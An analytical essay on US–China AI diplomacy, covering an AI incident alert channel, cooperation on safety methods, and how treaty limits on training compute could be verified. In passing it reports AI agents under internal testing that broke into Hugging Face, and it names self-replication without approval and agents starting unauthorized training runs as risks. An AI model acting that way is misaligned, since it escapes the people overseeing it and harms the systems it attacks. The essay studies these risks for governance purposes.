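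The 1963 US–Soviet hotline agreement didn't define which events required a message. In a separate 1971 agreement, each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. The AI channel needs both a working line and a rule about when to use it.

Working lines between American and Chinese officials have gone unanswered. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001, American officials called Chinese officers for hours without reaching anyone. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defense minister. Beijing refused, and its defense ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Beijing has also suspended military talks in protest, as it did after House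 Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

American officials tend to see crisis lines as a safety measure. Chinese officials have worried that such lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, and they have refused to talk as a way of showing displeasure. An AI alert would usually concern an accident, which gives Beijing less reason to refuse the call, but it might still refuse if the accident happened during a dispute over Taiwan.

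The design of the channel can reduce this problem. Technical staff should be able to exchange alerts without a minister's approval, as air traffic controllers do. The desks could send a test message every day and publish the share that the other side answered within ten minutes. If the tests went unanswered for a few weeks, everyone would know that the line wasn't working before they needed to use it.

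The United States and Russia made a similar arrangement in 2013, when they agreed to use their nuclear risk centers to ask about dangerous cyber incidents. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The warning reached Moscow but didn't settle the dispute, because the interference was deliberate. An incident channel is much more useful when neither side wanted the incident.

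### Subjects that rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) describes how joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give one partner an opportunity to harm the other, for instance through access to its systems. The risk therefore depends on the project as well as the partner.

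They conclude that two areas may be suitable for cooperation: research on how to verify claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, or agreed procedures for doing something safely. The incident channel is a good example of a protocol, because two governments can agree on the fields in an alert without showing each other a model.

Cooperation on testing is riskier. Officials can compare how often they repeat a test, how they isolate a model during testing and how they report uncertainty, while keeping the test questions secret. Bessent's phrase "best practices" could mean sharing only these methods or sharing the questions too, so officials need to specify which. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Washington also wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. This is fairly safe if they share the addresses and tactics of criminal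 groups, but much less so if they also reveal how they detect each other's spies.

Nuclear history offers a precedent for sharing safety methods with a rival. In 1962 American officials publicly described the idea of electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing a weapon without a code, partly so that the Soviet Union could build its own. They didn't have to share the locks themselves. Ding (2024) argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* that sharing only the idea works better for simple technologies than for complex ones, which partners often can't copy without long contact between engineers. By that reasoning, the two governments could begin with a written checklist for isolating models during dangerous tests, which would be much easier to justify than having Chinese engineers build a test environment inside an American lab.

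Abiri suggests that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. A shared list of duties would be useful even if each country ran its own tests, and it wouldn't require the neutral international tester included in some proposals. But the Trump administration prefers voluntary testing, so American officials would find it hard to promise that every American company would follow such a list.

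### What unofficial meetings have added

Scientists and retired officials can discuss subjects before governments are ready to. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had sent representatives to private meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. Experts convened by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have worked since 2019 on AI in national security, including what each side means by basic terms. Officials can't write a rule for reporting a "loss of control" if they don't agree on what the term means.

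The most specific proposals have come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and launching seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September, they called for agreements among national safety authorities on incident reporting and emergency plans, two years before Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel.

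Bessent proposed the alerts after a summer of AI hacking incidents, which gave officials enough reason of their own to act, so the agreement should not be attributed to the scientists. They contributed by having some of the definitions and proposals ready.

Unofficial talks continue alongside the government dialogue. In October, experts at a Brookings event discussed practical steps for the government dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that California could move first and build trust while Washington went more slowly. The state can require its companies to report incidents quickly, but it can't promise that the federal government will pass the reports to Beijing.

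Participants in these meetings can't commit their governments, and Chinese experts may be reluctant to depart from the official position. Travel restrictions have also made it harder for researchers from private Chinese labs to attend, although these researchers probably know more about a possible escape than retired diplomats do.

### The case against talking

Critics worry that Beijing will use the talks to delay American restrictions while its companies catch up. Trump gave them some reason to worry by suggesting that the Commerce Department may have held back on Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with China. But in two cases, Washington acted despite an upcoming meeting. The Commerce Department published its rule on rented computing on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, and American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation less than two weeks before the Manhattan talks.

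Another worry is that Chinese officials will learn more than they reveal. The receiver of any alert learns something about how fast the sender can detect a problem. Technical meetings could also help intelligence officers identify the people who know how to test dangerous models. The channel is less risky than the dialogue, because an alert can consist mostly of facts the victim could find in its own logs. Governments can limit the risk in meetings by agreeing on written questions beforehand and sending people who don't work on secret systems.

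The lack of enforcement is a stronger objection. If a Chinese lab's model attacked an American hospital and Beijing kept quiet, no court could punish Beijing. The same would be true of Washington if the roles were reversed. Yuyuan Tantian calls for consequences for failing to report but doesn't propose any.

The main penalty for hiding an accident would be lost trust, because the government that hid it would find it much harder to persuade its rival that the next attack was unintentional. Both sides therefore have a reason to report incidents that the other is likely to discover, but little reason to report an embarrassing escape that did no visible damage. Engineers would learn the most from these near misses. The two countries could collect them in summaries every few months, without naming the lab or the model.

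As critics say, none of this would slow the development of more dangerous models, which would require binding limits and a way for the two governments to inspect each other's compliance. An alert line is still worth having because it costs little and doesn't require either country to give up a model, a chip or a sale. Its success should be easy to judge by the end of 2027, based on whether officials have exchanged test messages and at least one real warning.

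## Mutual limits on development and how they could be verified

Washington and Beijing have not publicly discussed binding limits on AI development in their official dialogue, but researchers have drafted a treaty on such limits.

### What each limit would count

The most detailed proposals limit the scale of training, because computation is easier to measure than intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller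 runs would need neither.

That ceiling is a hundredth of the threshold used in both the abandoned American rule on model weights and China's draft export list. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so no lab could legally repeat that training run. Companies could keep using the models they already have.

The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the monitored range and four years to reach the banned level. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement can set its threshold in total operations or in operations per second. It considers only specialized AI chips, and leaves open whether people could break an agreement with consumer hardware.

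Any fixed limit on training computation will allow stronger models over time, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Such a restriction would be much harder to define than a limit on the number of operations, and it would forbid work that universities now publish freely.

A limit on release would instead be based on scores on agreed tests, for example of hacking or biological weapons skills. A developer whose model scored too high would have to fix the problem before offering the model widely or publishing its weights. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI, so a release limit would not have stopped them.

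Limits on automated research restrict the use of AI systems to help build their successors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions a possible ban on using AI for research that could set off uncontrolled AI development. Anthropic has set itself a milder limit of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

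Days are easy to count, but officials would have to decide what "improving the next model" means. They would presumably let an engineer ask a model to fix one line of training code, but not let a thousand AI agents run experiments overnight. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers install tools to detect agents that misuse computing resources, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs. Inspectors could examine the records from these tools.

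| Limit | What officials would count | Who would report to their government | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scale | Operations in each run and chips at each site | Developers and data center operators | Better methods that need less computing |
| Release of dangerous capabilities | Scores on agreed tests | Developers, before release | Models that a lab uses only internally |
| Automated AI research | Days before a model may work on its successor, or computing used by research agents | Developers | Research that a lab records as ordinary programming |

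Each government would then pass a declaration to the other, which would have to decide whether to believe it.

### Why each side is tempted to race

A simple game shows the problem. Each country either restrains its developers or races. Each cell below lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
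| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that if China restrains, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

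Restraint can hold if the countries play many rounds and each will answer cheating by racing from then on. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. A government that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. If the other side takes *k* rounds to notice cheating, a cheater gets 5 for *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that:

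[5(1 − d^k) + d^k] / (1 − d)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, which gives:

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

For a deal to hold, *d* must be at least 0.5 if the other side sees cheating after one round, about 0.71 if it takes two rounds, and about 0.84 if it takes four. Faster detection therefore lets less patient governments keep a deal.

The formula also shows how quickly inspectors must detect cheating. Suppose a round lasts a month. A government with a *d* of 0.95 will keep the agreement even if the other side would need 13 months to notice cheating. If *d* is 0.8, the other side has to notice within three months. If a government expects whoever leads next year to win permanently, it cares little about later rounds. Its *d* is therefore low, and the agreement would hold only if cheating could be detected very quickly.

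### What the table leaves out

Both countries could suffer from a disaster that only one of them caused. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between pausing completely and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk is added to the payoffs above and a catastrophe is worth −10 to both countries, racing alone is worth 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 10 = 2.75, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint. Neither country would then gain by cheating if the other kept its word.

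But if the rival is already racing, and a second racer adds no risk, racing too is worth −0.65 and holding back is worth −1.5. So each country would hold back only if it believed the other would too. Verification would still matter, mainly to reassure each country that the other was holding back.

The table also treats the two countries as equals. A freeze at today's level would keep American developers ahead, so Beijing might value joint restraint at much less than 3. A laboratory game suggests that the country behind may be harder to restrain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players became more likely to choose unsafe development after a competitor did, and their position in the race also affected their choices. Their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their choices. The game was simplified and played by people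 rather than governments, but the result fits the worry that pressure from a rival can push even cautious players into taking risks.

Private companies further complicate mutual limits because they face a similar dilemma among themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that leading developers increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. A government could also sign an agreement in good faith and not know that one of its companies was breaking it.

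### Two models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a one-time race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

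How much safety the teams choose depends partly on their enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. It also depends on µ, the top of the range from which the teams' abilities are drawn. When µ is high, ability matters more than cutting corners.

If no team knows its own ability or any other team's, the teams settle on a safety level of µ/(en), where *n* is the number of teams, or on full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams and both µ and *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it rises to 80 percent. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, reduces the chance to zero in the two-team case.

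Knowing more about a rival can make the race more dangerous. If the same two teams can see each other's abilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. A verification system should therefore show whether a country is following the rules while revealing as little as possible about how good its models are.

The model also offers some support for keeping the United States well ahead. When abilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore makes the outcome safer, provided the leader uses it to improve safety.

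The model's payoffs are a weak point because, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts every team equally. A government that expected an accident to hurt mainly its rival would behave differently. The model also includes no treaty and no second round, although Armstrong and colleagues say coordination could let teams escape the race to the bottom.

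Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect threats to restrain states where trust cannot. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states will disable threatening AI projects, by sabotage if possible, before a rival can turn a superintelligence against them. The expectation of such attacks should then deter everyone from trying to dominate. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

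In the payoff table, deterrence lowers the 5 that a country gets from racing alone. If the expected damage from sabotage brought that payoff below 3, cheating on a restrained rival would leave the country worse off, even in a single round.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but lists serious weaknesses. Deterrence would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently, and could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike on a data center. A government might then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and starting a war.

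Deterrence also requires verification. A government that mistook a weather model for a forbidden training run could attack a project that broke no rule. A list of data centers drawn up for inspectors could also serve as a list of targets, so both sides would be reluctant to hand one over.

### Declarations and chip counts

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two main tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared computing did what its owner says, and that nobody is hiding additional computing. The paper describes plausible ways to do both for projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months, but many of the necessary devices do not exist yet.

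The natural first step is for each government to declare its large data centers, along with the owner and chips of each. The other government could compare the list with satellite pictures, construction records and its own intelligence.

Some checks are already practical. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections of data centers as relatively established, but audits of how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer are still novel. The United States already has licensing rules for exported chips, so it could try both methods on those chips before relying on them in an agreement.

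Inspectors would then count the chips. This is feasible for new chips because few companies make advanced AI chips, but harder for older ones, many of which have already been sold and resold. A Chinese operator with smuggled chips would also be reluctant to declare them unless the US government promised not to punish it.

A chip count accurate enough to police the largest training runs could be far too rough to police a strict ban. Suppose a country has a million H100s and inspectors miss 1 percent of them. At the speed per chip used above, the 10,000 hidden chips would need about eight months for a run of 10^26 operations, but less than three days to reach Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24.

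### Power meters and inspectors

Power use gives a second estimate of how much computing is happening. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that would measure electricity and other physical signals inside a data center. Inspectors could then check whether the declared work accounts for all the measured activity. Before inspectors can rely on this method, engineers have to learn how much power a given training run should use. Even then, small violations could go undetected because they fall within the margin of error.

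Electricity use is less useful for finding hidden sites. With cooling, 10,000 H100s draw roughly 15 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory, so intelligence agencies would have to work out which of thousands of industrial buildings contained chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspections of data centers as currently deployable but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form, which combines short-notice visits with destructive testing of chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

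*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access can often make up for missing technology. Governments that can't yet build a trustworthy monitoring device could station people on site instead. The difficulty would then be political rather than technical, because each side would be letting the other's specialists work beside its most valuable models.

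Inspectors on a site visit can count chips, but they can't see what the chips are doing. Arms inspectors once had a similar problem with two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned. They told the missiles apart by using a detector to measure neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

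### Devices on chips and records of training

Security features built into chips could record what each chip does and let inspectors analyze the record without seeing the model. Some AI chips already have versions of these features to protect against hackers. But a government would have to trust the chip's maker. Beijing would suspect Nvidia of leaving a backdoor for American spies, and Washington would suspect Huawei of helping China cheat.

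Separate devices attached to the network cables between chips may be easier to accept, because experts from both countries could design and examine them together. Inspectors could also add some versions to chips already in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without a processor that both sides have to trust. The fingerprints would provide raw evidence of what the chips had done, but wouldn't show whether that work was allowed or whether the country had other chips elsewhere.

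Training records could help answer the first of those questions. A developer would save copies of its model at regular intervals, along with the data and code used in between. Inspectors would rerun the training from randomly chosen intervals on computers both sides had secured, and compare the results with the saved copies.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified ten. Inspectors who repeat 50 of them have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one false interval. If they repeat 200, the chance rises to 89 percent, but they need a fifth of the computing used in the original run. Researchers also do not yet know how to detect data and code designed to fool the check.

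### Whistleblowers and overlapping checks

Whistleblower programs need no new hardware, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. A large secret project needs many engineers, any of whom might report it. How well these programs work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

An American engineer would have a much better chance of safely reporting a violation than a Chinese engineer would. More than a thousand employees of American AI companies have publicly asked for tools to slow AI development, while researchers at some private Chinese labs need permission to travel. Washington might therefore take longer than Beijing to detect cheating by the other side. Interviewing Chinese researchers in a third country might help, if their families could come too.

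Baker and colleagues list six largely independent layers of verification: features on chips, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If a cheater has a chance *p* of being caught in each round, restraint is the better choice when *d* is at least 1/(1 + p). One layer with a 20 percent chance of catching a cheater requires a *d* of about 0.83. Six independent layers, each with that chance, would together catch a cheater 74 percent of the time and lower the required *d* to about 0.58.

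False alarms also add up. If each layer produces a false alarm in 2 percent of rounds, six layers will produce at least one in about 11 percent. An agreement that collapsed after the first alarm wouldn't last long, so the accused country would need a chance to explain and accept an inspection before its rival resumed racing.

If Trump and Xi agreed on limits tomorrow, their governments could start verifying them with declarations, visits, intelligence and whistleblowers. These methods might reveal a project with tens of thousands of chips, but they would give much less assurance about compliance with a ceiling as low as 10^24 operations, or about how a lab uses AI in its own research.

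### The case for a negotiated slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for preparation, not a slowdown at that point.

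Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting such evaluators.

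Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race, but the industry may not be the right group to set the pace. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal. OpenAI itself had argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

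Politicians and voters have some sympathy for a slower pace. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. The poll question didn't cover whether they would accept limits if China refused them.

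Supporters of mutual limits disagree about how to get China to accept them. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could replace trust. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and calls for Washington to threaten to restrict trade until Beijing agrees to mutual limits. This threat could make racing less attractive, but China can also restrict trade, including in the rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need.

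### The case for keeping the lead

The Trump administration prefers to continue AI development. On September 29, the president and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

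People who consider an American lead safer argue that a country well ahead has time to be careful, and that it couldn't regain a lead it had given up if the other side cheated. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty. They also estimate that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

Amodei shares part of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued in November that a complete pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down, talk to China and keep export controls. He also supports three bills, including the Chip Security Act, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable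 precautions.

Export controls may preserve enough of a lead for American companies to slow down somewhat on their own, but they also give Beijing a reason to see any proposed limit as an attempt to keep China behind. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks that reaction could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

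Chip smuggling and the fake accounts that American companies blame on Chinese labs are weak evidence that China would break an agreement it had signed, because in those cases companies were breaking American rules that Beijing had never accepted. Beijing has its own doubts about Washington, which shut off Fable overnight and has changed its chip rules several times. The risk of cheating is a strong argument against a strict treaty today, because neither side could detect small violations quickly, but it is a weaker argument against a limit that a country could break only by using tens of thousands of chips for months.

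American companies would also need their own government's help. Leicht warns that one major developer outside an agreement could leave the risk almost as high as before, and that the president might be able to use antitrust law against companies that coordinate. Trump has shown no interest in a slowdown, and Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time.

The US and Chinese governments could test verification without agreeing to slow down. Each could choose one data center with a few thousand chips, remove its secret models, and let the other's engineers spend a year trying to fool the power sensors and network devices. Neither country would give up any lead it has, and both would learn how long cheating can go unnoticed.
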